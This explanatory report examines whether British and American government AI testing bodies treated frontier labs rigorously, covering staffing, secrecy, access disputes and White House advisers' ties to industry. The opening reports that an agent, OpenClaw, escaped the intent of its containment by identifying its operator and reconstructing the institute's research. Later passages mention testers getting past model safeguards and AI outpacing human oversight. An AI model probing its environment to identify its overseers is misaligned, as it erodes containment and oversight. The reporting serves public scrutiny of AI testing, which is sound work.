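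AISI also put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, into a closed environment on its own research platform to see what it could learn there. Despite the institute's initial precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity. Both publications were more embarrassing for AISI than for any company. They suggest that AISI reports bad results, but also that its containment was not yet good enough for the models it was testing.

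### What it keeps private

In 2024 the Commons science committee called on the institute to disclose which models it had tested before release, summarise the results and say whether it had asked for changes, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. The last item matters most for judging leniency. The public would know that the institute's advice counted if a company made nine of ten requested changes, and might wonder why if the institute had requested none.

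The AI Security Institute has since published much more, but it states in its research agenda that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. This is partly justified, since a detailed account of how to get past a safeguard would help anyone trying to do so. But the institute could give the same reason for withholding information that would be of very little use to an attacker, such as a table showing how many serious flaws each company's models had and how many remained at release.

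It is not clear how much say companies have over what AISI publishes. In the pilot review run by the nonprofit METR, described earlier, companies could redact what they had shared. Redaction came up in Parliament again in November 2026, when Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, said Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence published by an evaluator he did not name (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). AISI may have stronger terms than such evaluators, though it too needs the companies' permission to test.

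The institute also works with the companies it tests. Its website describes close collaborations that let it "support their safety-related decisions". If the institute helps design a safeguard and later tests that safeguard, it is partly assessing its own work. This problem would exist even if the institute employed no former lab staff.

Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete on September 7, 2026, that it had asked to meet the institute almost two months earlier and had received no firm reply until that week. A slow reply over the summer is not evidence of capture. But committees are among the few outsiders who can ask why a finding stayed private, and AISI has been less impressive in dealing with them than in testing models.

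### The change of name and remit

Critics who want the institute to examine everyday harms object to a different kind of leniency. AISI, whose name changed from "Safety" to "Security" in 2025, has a research agenda that prioritises hacking, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and risks from autonomous systems. The agenda does not list discrimination, for example by software that sorts job applications, so a company whose product treats applicants unfairly has little reason to expect scrutiny from the institute.

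However, the change is smaller than the new name suggests. The website also lists research on how AI might influence people's views and reduce their autonomy, and on how society can withstand widespread use of AI. The institute also did not drop concerns about losing control of AI. In a letter to Parliament about the renamed institute, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

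Former lab staff may have agreed with these priorities, since many people at the labs hold similar views about which risks are most serious. But a minister announced the change, and national security is an ordinary concern of governments. There is no public evidence that former lab staff or a company asked for the change.

### Has it ever delayed a release?

There seems to be no public example of AISI delaying a model's release. It may have done so privately, for example by persuading a company to spend another fortnight on a filter. It may have found a problem and advised against release, but the company went ahead anyway. Or perhaps no model it tested was dangerous enough to hold back. These possibilities would reflect very differently on the institute, but outsiders can't tell which is true without knowing what it advised.

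AISI had no power to insist in any of these cases. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in November 2026 that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". MLex reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identifies harm.

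In its response to the science committee, the government had agreed that AI needed its own legislation and had promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Even that plan aimed to strengthen the institute's voluntary collaboration with developers. By November 2026, Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

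### How AISI lost access to new models in 2026

Companies were already not cooperating fully in 2024. According to Computer Weekly, the science committee was concerned about reports that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Companies had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley Park summit the previous November.

By the first half of 2026 AISI was in a stronger position. In June a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of a handful of organisations that had received both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before release. But the American government was taking more control over who could use such models. Earlier in the year, according to Bloomberg, it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In July Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that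 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

On September 9, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI had not received Anthropic's newest model. It was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. At first this looked like the company's own decision, and Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

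On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) called this the institute's second blow of the month.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the request. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, made it to ensure that American systems were secure before foreign partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". That is hard to reconcile with the access to Mythos and Fable that the British minister had described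 in June, unless American agencies had finished with those models first. Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It announced Mythos 5.1 as available only to certain American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. OpenAI's response is less clear.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again share models with Britain before release. In *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Straits Times interprets this as a softer stance on international safety work. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access.

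Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It was longer for Anthropic's models, with at least 32 days between the first reports about Mythos 5.1 and the news of the reversal.

The two episodes suggest that AISI gets early access to models only if the company is willing and the White House does not object. In 2024 some developers seem to have held models back without any known order from the US government. In 2026 that government asked two companies to stop cooperating with AISI, and at least one of them apparently did.

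A British law, such as the inspection powers ministers proposed in October 2026, might remove the first obstacle but not the second. Most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. An American lab that received a British demand and a contrary request from the White House could not satisfy both. Britain's strongest threat would be to bar the model from its own market, and British businesses and hospitals might object to that before the lab did.

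The institute's former lab employees could have done little about this dispute, because the obstacle in September was in the White House. There is no sign that AISI's staffing provoked the request, which the official explained by the companies' nationality.

### The letter to the prime minister

On November 29, seven weeks after the reversal, the institute's two directors wrote to Burnham about the growing risks of AI. He quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and had the institute publish it. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call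 recursive self-improvement.

Their main conclusion was that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability "to oversee and control them", potentially causing significant harm, though they remained "highly uncertain" about this. They were firmer that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes them as saying there was "no reliable evidence" that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

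The passages that Burnham read out contain warnings but no request for new powers. Burnham himself proposed an international agreement under which people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts, perhaps working inside the labs, check how developers manage those risks. He also wanted to keep the most capable models away from people who would misuse them.

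Taken alone, the letter is evidence against leniency. An institute that wanted mainly to please the labs would probably not have told the prime minister that the labs' safety techniques might not be good enough, especially so soon after losing access to their models.

But the letter is only a limited test of the institute's independence, because leaders of the labs were issuing similar warnings. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on governments to "pace the frontier". Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis the day before the directors wrote to him, and he told the committee that even people in the labs were worried about the lack of guardrails. A critic could therefore say that the letter repeated a view of the future that the institute shared with the labs. The passages Burnham quoted also named no company, so no particular lab had to answer for anything.

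Both readings could be true. The directors also had measurements to support them, such as the falling doubling time for hacking tasks, and Woollacott reports that Burnham's comments drew on this research. People who share an expectation can still test it honestly. A better sign of independence would be for the institute to publicly find a company's safeguards inadequate while that company insisted they were fine.

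The government's response gives AISI more influence but does not yet give it authority. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) promises that the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offers the institute's expertise to companies that want their models independently evaluated. The Budget also provided another £500 million for purposes including testing frontier AI and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement doesn't give the institute's share.

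### Staffing or lack of power?

AISI's technical results probably owe a good deal to its staff, because testers without much skill would not have found a way past every system's safeguards. How much of that skill came from frontier labs is unknown. The institute also needed the access that companies chose to give it. The business committee likewise attributes AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wants the government to protect both.

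AISI failed to obtain models in September and could not forbid any release because it lacked legal power and because Britain hosts few of the leading developers. Replacing every former OpenAI employee with a career civil servant would have changed neither cause, and it might have made the institute slower to notice what a company had left out.

The reason for AISI's secrecy is harder to identify. The institute could probably publish more without a new law, unless its agreements with companies prevent it. Ministers may prefer discretion for national security reasons. Staff may prefer it because they need the companies' cooperation, or because some hope to work for them later. Each of these reasons would lead to the same short public summary, so only the institute's test plans, drafts and correspondence with companies could show which one mattered.

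Staffing may matter more from now on. If AISI writes standards that other governments adopt, its researchers' assumptions about what counts as adequate testing will affect many more decisions than a report on one model would. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access to models and to help build an industry of independent evaluation firms, which the national accreditation service could certify. That would reduce AI companies' influence over the institute, but only if the standards for evaluators are not simply the ones those companies already use.

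## Has the US government's AI testing center been rigorous or lenient?

The American testing center has worked with many of the same companies as Britain's institute, but with far less money and much less stable leadership. Its published evaluations are careful. But since the end of 2024, every model it has publicly evaluated on its own has been Chinese, so outsiders can judge its methods much better than its treatment of American labs.

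### From "safety" to "Super Intelligence"

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction and placed it inside NIST. According to EA Crux Project, an online reference wiki, its first budget, in March 2024, was $10 million. Elizabeth Kelly, who later joined Anthropic, ran the institute from February 2024 to February 2025. During that time, the institute signed its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and drafted guidance for developers on preventing misuse. It also worked with the British institute to test two American models before their release.

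In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the testing center the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the task of helping American innovation as well as evaluating it. The following March, NIST (2026) listed the center's focus areas as spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging the adoption of American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. The list does not include checking American companies' claims, although supporting secure deployment comes close. An administration may legitimately want its AI industry to succeed, but this mission gives the center a reason to be lenient with American companies, whoever works there.

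Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes President Trump's order that the executive branch replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The center's latest name, CAISSI, reflects that change.

### Paul Christiano and his critics at NIST

The center's best-known lab veteran is Paul Christiano, whose team at OpenAI worked on making language models do what people intend. In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff objected to his expected appointment and some had threatened to resign. They feared his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its members consider human extinction through AI an urgent problem. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed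 Christiano head of AI safety the next month.

The report relied on anonymous sources, so it is hard to know how many people objected. They reportedly feared that Christiano would bring a particular view of which risks matter, which could distort a test programme even if he treated every company strictly. This differs from the usual worry about industry hires, because they did not accuse him of wanting to protect OpenAI.

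Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, and that many people think the small center has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The center's public work offers little support for his critics' fear. Its evaluations cover hacking, programming, science and mathematics, and none centers on the extinction scenarios that worried them. But the public record doesn't show who chose these subjects or what the center tested without publishing the results.

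### Why did Collin Burns leave?

In April 2026, the Commerce Department picked Burns, who had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, to lead the center. Two accounts of what happened next differ on important details. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the administration asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Other outlets say he had been in the post for four days. Unnamed sources told Mitchell that the Commerce Department had chosen Chris Fall for the job while Burns was still going through onboarding. The department confirmed Fall's selection and thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

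The accounts agree that the department chose Burns and then replaced him very quickly, but they differ on whether he had properly started. The department gave no reason for the change, so its statements don't contradict the Post's explanation.

That explanation is plausible because the administration was in a legal battle with Anthropic at the time. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. Yet the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model that same month, so the government was apparently willing to use the company's product while refusing to let a former employee run its testing center.

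Burns had a potential conflict of interest because he would have overseen tests of his recent employer's models. Nobody has reported that the White House considered a narrower remedy, such as recusing him from decisions about Anthropic. Christiano also kept his job, so the administration probably did not object to former AI lab employees in general.

Fall had a much more conventional background for a federal science post. He had spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government. Before that, he led the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration. He had also worked at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office.

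He resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official then said his appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The department had not mentioned this when it announced him as the center's next director in April. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. Raman had previously been an engineering dean at Purdue University. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November.

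### What the center has published

The center's public evaluations of particular models divide sharply by date and country:

| Published | Model | Developer and country | Main result or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version | Anthropic, United States | Joint test with the British institute; testers got past the built-in safeguards in most cases |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI, United States | Joint test of hacking, biology and software skills |
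| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek, China | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China | Comparison with American and Chinese models, including on political bias |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | About eight months behind the leading American models |
| Summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | Assessment of an open-weight model |
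| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | Joint test with the British institute; far behind the best American models at hacking |

According to NIST, the center has also published work on methods, including draft guidance on misuse in 2024, a second draft of that guidance and work on the security of AI agents in 2025, and, in 2026, papers on the statistics of evaluations and on monitoring AI systems after release. This work helps other testers, but the public cannot learn from it how safe a given company's product is.

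The center has tested American models since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic described its work on their products in 2025, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the center signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. But the public learned about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent from OpenAI, which could decide how to describe them.

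### Did American and Chinese models get the same treatment?

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best place to check, because CAISI (2026) explained its method in some detail. The center ran the model on nine benchmarks in five fields and compared it with three American models. To combine the scores, it used a technique from school testing, which treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

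*p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)*

where *θᵢ* is the model's ability, *δⱼ* is the difficulty of the task, and *σ* is a function that turns the difference into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50 percent chance of solving it. The center estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results and converted abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a typical task, Opus therefore had about three times DeepSeek's odds of success, and GPT-5.5 had more than ten times.

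By DeepSeek's published figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, while the center found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Much of the difference came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 60 percent. On a partly private test of abstract reasoning, V4 Pro scored 46 percent and Opus 63 percent.

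Several details suggest that the center tested DeepSeek fairly. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It gave the models comparable computing budgets and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. It reported that DeepSeek outscored Opus on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics. It also reported that DeepSeek was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, even though the center's mission includes promoting American AI.

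The size of the gap still depends on which benchmarks the center chose and how it weighted them. It gave each of the five fields equal weight, so mathematics, in which DeepSeek had nearly perfect scores, counted for only a fifth of the total. Outsiders also can't rerun private tests, although keeping tests private stops developers from training their models on the answers.

The treatment starts to differ in the joint report on Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers gave models 41 real flaws in the software engine behind Google's Chrome browser and measured how far they could turn each one into an attack. Kimi never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated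 company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models reached an average of 28.5 steps.

For these tests, the two institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do, which is a sound way to measure ability. But the report also evaluates Kimi's safeguards, which did not stop the Chinese model from attempting attacks, and gives no comparable result for the American models' safeguards. Readers therefore cannot tell how easily someone could get the same help with hacking from a more capable American model.

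Some of this difference comes from the center's mandate. NIST asks it to assess the capabilities of both American and adversary systems, but to look for hidden backdoors and foreign influence only in adversaries' systems. The evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking therefore included a "CCP alignment score", which measures how closely a model follows the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The center scored OpenAI's GPT-5 on it too, but on a test built around one government's propaganda, it will mostly be models from that country that score poorly.

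The center therefore seems to have measured American and Chinese models fairly but been much more willing to publish the weaknesses of Chinese ones. Britain's institute published an evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while the American center has published no comparable report. Transformer adds that the release documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American center found. But the companies write these documents, which makes them an imperfect record of what the center found.

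### The end of public reports on American models

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed the Treasury, the NSA, the government's cybersecurity agency, NIST and White House officials to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyberattack capabilities, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. The center would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

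Anthropic's dispute with the government that month shows why the pause mattered. The Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreign access to its newest models because of fears about their hacking abilities. The center seems to have tested one of the models days before, but Transformer reports that the findings had little influence on the decision. The department lifted the restriction after about two weeks. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the center's researchers agreed the company's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The claim may well have been true, but the center published nothing that would let outsiders check it, so the public learned what the investigators thought from the company under investigation.

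The pause was also less complete than some reports suggest. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, so the center must have published its assessment of the model after the order to stop, and the Kimi K3 report followed in July. In November ABC News reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. By early December it was releasing guidance again. NIST had issued advice on handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, and was inviting comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help AI gives someone with a task. Neither document evaluates a named American model.

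Members of Congress objected to the pause. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and praised the center for exposing security flaws in Chinese models. He accepted that the NSA had a legitimate role in testing, so he was not opposing all secrecy. In August, Congress asked why the reports on how safely certain systems performed had suddenly stopped.

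By then the White House was already helping to run the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it with him about six months earlier, which would be around when Burns was removed. The administration now planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

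Some people see an advantage in this arrangement, because a testing body close to the president might get more attention and money. That closeness could also help the center's findings inform decisions like the one about Anthropic's models. The risk is that the officials who decide how to treat a company could also decide which findings about it anyone else sees.

### Why did the center go quiet?

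Former lab staff are a poor explanation for the pause in the center's reports. Christiano held the same post when the center published its tests of Claude and o1 in 2024 and when officials stopped the reports in 2026. The order came from outside the center, and the man running the center at the time had come from MITRE and the government. Keeping a former Anthropic researcher out of the top job did not protect the center's independence.

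Lab alumni could still have been lenient in tests that nobody outside has seen. We also can't tell from the record how the center would behave under a lab veteran, because Burns, who came from a lab, was in charge for at most a few days. Among its other leaders, Kelly came from the White House, Fall from MITRE and Raman from a university.

Political control fits the timing best. Within about six months, the White House reportedly removed a director, stopped the reports and became more involved in management. There were also rivalries inside the administration. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Cairncross believed that the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the June order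 gave a new group work that the center was already doing. But political control explains how officials could silence the center, not what they wanted to achieve.

The pause may have been meant to protect real secrets. The reported reason was concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and a detailed report on what each model can do might show attackers which one to use. This would also explain why the center could still publish on Kimi K3, which was much weaker at hacking than the best American models. Yet Britain had published its findings on Mythos in April, so a public summary was possible. Security also does little to explain why the Commerce Department removed a section on the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website. The department had already announced the agreements, and it gave no reason for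 removing the section.

Lack of money explains the center's small size better than its silence. The center's regular budget in 2026 was $10 million, the same as the first budget reported in 2024, and money was not noticeably scarcer in June than in May. Transformer puts the center's funding for the year at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. It therefore says the British institute has almost six times as much money, while the Associated Press says about eight times. The British institute also has more than three times the staff, which may help explain why it finds more flaws.

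The center might not get more money soon. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million for it, but a House spending limit held a separate bill to $20 million. The second bill would also write the center's role into law, making it harder for an administration to sideline. According to Transformer, neither bill would require companies to act on the center's findings.

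The remaining possibility is pressure from industry. A pause in public reports suits any company that fears bad publicity, and some features of the June order suggest that officials listened to companies. The order asks developers to voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before release, while an earlier draft reportedly called for 90 days. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the order as a sign that "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, still dominated the administration's policy. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) criticises the administration as susceptible to outside interests. But these arguments concern the order as a whole, and no one has produced evidence that a company asked for the center's reports to stop.

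In the week before the pause became known, OpenAI publicly called on policymakers to strengthen the center. The Associated Press says OpenAI wanted the center to get more money and support. On a generous reading, OpenAI had learned that good government testers are useful. The center's staff had found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI's own staff had missed, and customers may trust a model more if a competent public body has examined it. OpenAI would have had little reason to ask Congress to fund better testers if it wanted an ignorant regulator.

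The less generous reading is that OpenAI prefers a well-funded center with no power over it to a regulator that could block a release. With a respected voluntary tester in place, the company could argue that binding rules were unnecessary, much as Yew and Judge fear, and states might find it harder to justify their own laws. The draft bill with $100 million for the center also contained a provision to override state AI laws, and many Democrats found that provision too broad.

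Both motives could be at work, and the request for money fits either. OpenAI's motives would be clearer if we knew whether it would support giving the center the power to publish a damaging finding over the company's objection, or to delay a release until the company had fixed the problem.

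## What happened when technology investors and executives took White House AI posts?

Three of the Trump administration's main AI advisers came from the technology industry, but not from frontier labs. David Sacks invested in start-ups. Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm. Michael Kratsios was an executive at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and sells to the military.

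| Adviser | Previous job | White House post | Interests kept or sold | Published ethics waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Co-founder of Craft Ventures | AI and crypto czar, named December 2024, left March 2026 | Moved to sell stakes in Meta, Amazon and xAI; kept 449 AI-related investments, directly or through Craft | Two, in March 2025 |
| Sriram Krishnan | General partner at Andreessen Horowitz, 2021 to November 2024 | Senior policy adviser on AI, named December 2024, left June 2026 | Unclear | None known |
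| Michael Kratsios | Managing director at Scale AI, March 2021 to January 2025 | Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy since March 2025 | Held Scale AI shares and options, no longer listed in 2026 | None known |

Sacks's arrangement was the most unusual. He was a special government employee, a temporary status that limits a person to 130 days' work a year, so he could remain a general partner at Craft. Senator Warren's office (2025) published a letter asking whether he had exceeded the limit, since the number of days he had worked was not public. His waivers let him work on policies that could affect his own investments. According to The Lever, his crypto waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability", meaning rules for a whole industry rather than one company's case.

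The dispute over his AI holdings depends largely on what counts as an AI company. The White House said he had sold, or started to sell, over 99 percent of the holdings that might raise a concern. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) counted 449 remaining AI holdings. His filings classed 438 of them as software or hardware companies, though they promote AI products or services. The filings don't give values for the remaining stakes, so outsiders can't tell how much of his money depended on AI policy.

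Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert, said David Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Sacks replied that the Office of Government Ethics had approved them and that the job had cost him a lot of money.

Kratsios's finances raise fewer questions. The disclosure in ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios* shows shares and vested options in Scale AI, each worth between $1 million and $5 million. Kratsios's *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2026) lists neither, though it doesn't give the date he disposed of them. His influence on the decisions below is also harder to trace than that of Sacks or Krishnan.

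### Overriding state AI laws

American states have passed more than 100 laws on AI, most of them about deepfakes or transparency. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for months for federal action against such laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules would slow the industry and give China an advantage. Sacks also called for a single national framework. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws it considered too burdensome. Krishnan was "instrumental" in crafting the order, according to The American Conservative's *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*.

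The order gave these companies much of what they wanted, but not a national framework, which only Congress could pass. The idea had failed the first few times Sacks pushed for it, so his persistence may have mattered. But many people with no stake in AI also dislike having 50 sets of rules, and agreement between an adviser and an industry doesn't show which of them persuaded the president.

OpenAI's position later became less clear. Semafor reported in May 2026 that the company was seeking state-level regulation with the White House's blessing. Yet OpenAI's president was helping to fund a political group that wanted to override state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*.

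### Selling chips abroad

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, wanted permission to sell them around the world. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that export limits would push Chinese companies to develop more powerful alternatives. Sacks made a similar case inside the White House, saying the best way to beat China was to flood the world with American technology. Five people who knew of the discussions told the Times that he also opposed rules that would have made it hard for foreign companies to buy American chips for data centers abroad.

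The government changed chip export policy in ways Nvidia wanted. In May 2025 the Commerce Department began to rescind the Biden administration's export rule, according to Akin (2025), and Sacks negotiated a deal to send 500,000 chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. Some White House officials feared that China would gain access to those chips. In July Sacks and Huang met Trump in the Oval Office, and Trump cleared Nvidia to sell chips to China before the meeting ended.

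Nvidia gained less from the July decision than it had hoped. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that China was still blocking Chinese companies from buying the chips a year later. Sacks's spokeswoman said that he had formed his views by talking to many people and that none of his holdings benefited from the Emirates deal. Nvidia said its main contact on foreign sales was Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, not Sacks.

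### Testing models before release

Anthropic and OpenAI supported the May 2026 draft of Trump's order on advanced AI, which proposed that companies voluntarily give the government 90 days of access to models before release (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). The draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Some industry officials wanted to cut the 90 days to 14.

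Sacks had left his post by then, but he co-chaired the president's science and technology council with Kratsios and still attended briefings on the order. He reportedly indicated he would not oppose it. On May 21, the day of the planned signing, he called Trump to object. Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also spoke to the president. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

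Sacks argued that voluntary testing could become licensing in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. These worries had some basis. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the law firm Taft wrote that taking part might become an industry norm under the final version. Moriarty (2026) reported in June, in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, that Sacks also put America's lead over China at only six to nine months. A 90-day wait would be a third to a half of that lead, although a company can keep developing its next model while the government examines the last one.

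In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) acknowledge that the draft had real drawbacks but think they were worth accepting. They argue that without an agreed process, officials will still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that change from case to case.

Twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed the 30-day version. The Commerce Secretary also gained a role in consultations, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The opponents therefore won a shorter period but did not stop the testing system.

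### Were these simply the president's own policies?

Supporters of the advisers can argue that an elected president chose these policies and then picked people who already agreed with him. When Trump announced Sacks's appointment in December 2024, Fortune (2024) wrote that the new position underscored his intent to boost AI and crypto. That same month, a law firm predicted that Sacks would probably oppose rules that might stifle AI. Three days after taking office, Trump revoked his predecessor's AI policies. A source quoted in Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said Trump delayed the testing order mainly because he "just hates regulation".

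If Trump would have made the same decisions without Sacks, Sacks's business interests did not affect them. The appointments therefore do not by themselves prove capture. Voters are entitled to elect a president who favours an industry, and he is entitled to appoint people who share his views.

But a dislike of regulation does not determine how many chips to send to the Emirates, or whether testers should have 90 days or 30. Trump's first administration had restricted chip sales to China, so the 2025 decision reversed his own policy. In a May 2026 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 79 percent of Republican voters favoured government tests before release. The wording of such polls can affect the results, but it would be hard to claim that these voters had elected Trump to prevent testing.

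Companies and investors can also help elect a president. Sacks hosted a $12 million fundraiser for Trump in 2024, and Andreessen Horowitz's two founders each gave $2.5 million to a group that supported him. If donations influenced the policies or the appointments, industry had influence before any adviser started work, and rules about what advisers may own would not have prevented it.

### The measures against Anthropic

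The government's treatment of Anthropic, a leading lab, in 2026 suggests that the AI industry as a whole had not captured the White House. The Pentagon broke with the company in February, and after the Commerce Department's June order on foreign access, Anthropic took Mythos and Fable offline entirely.

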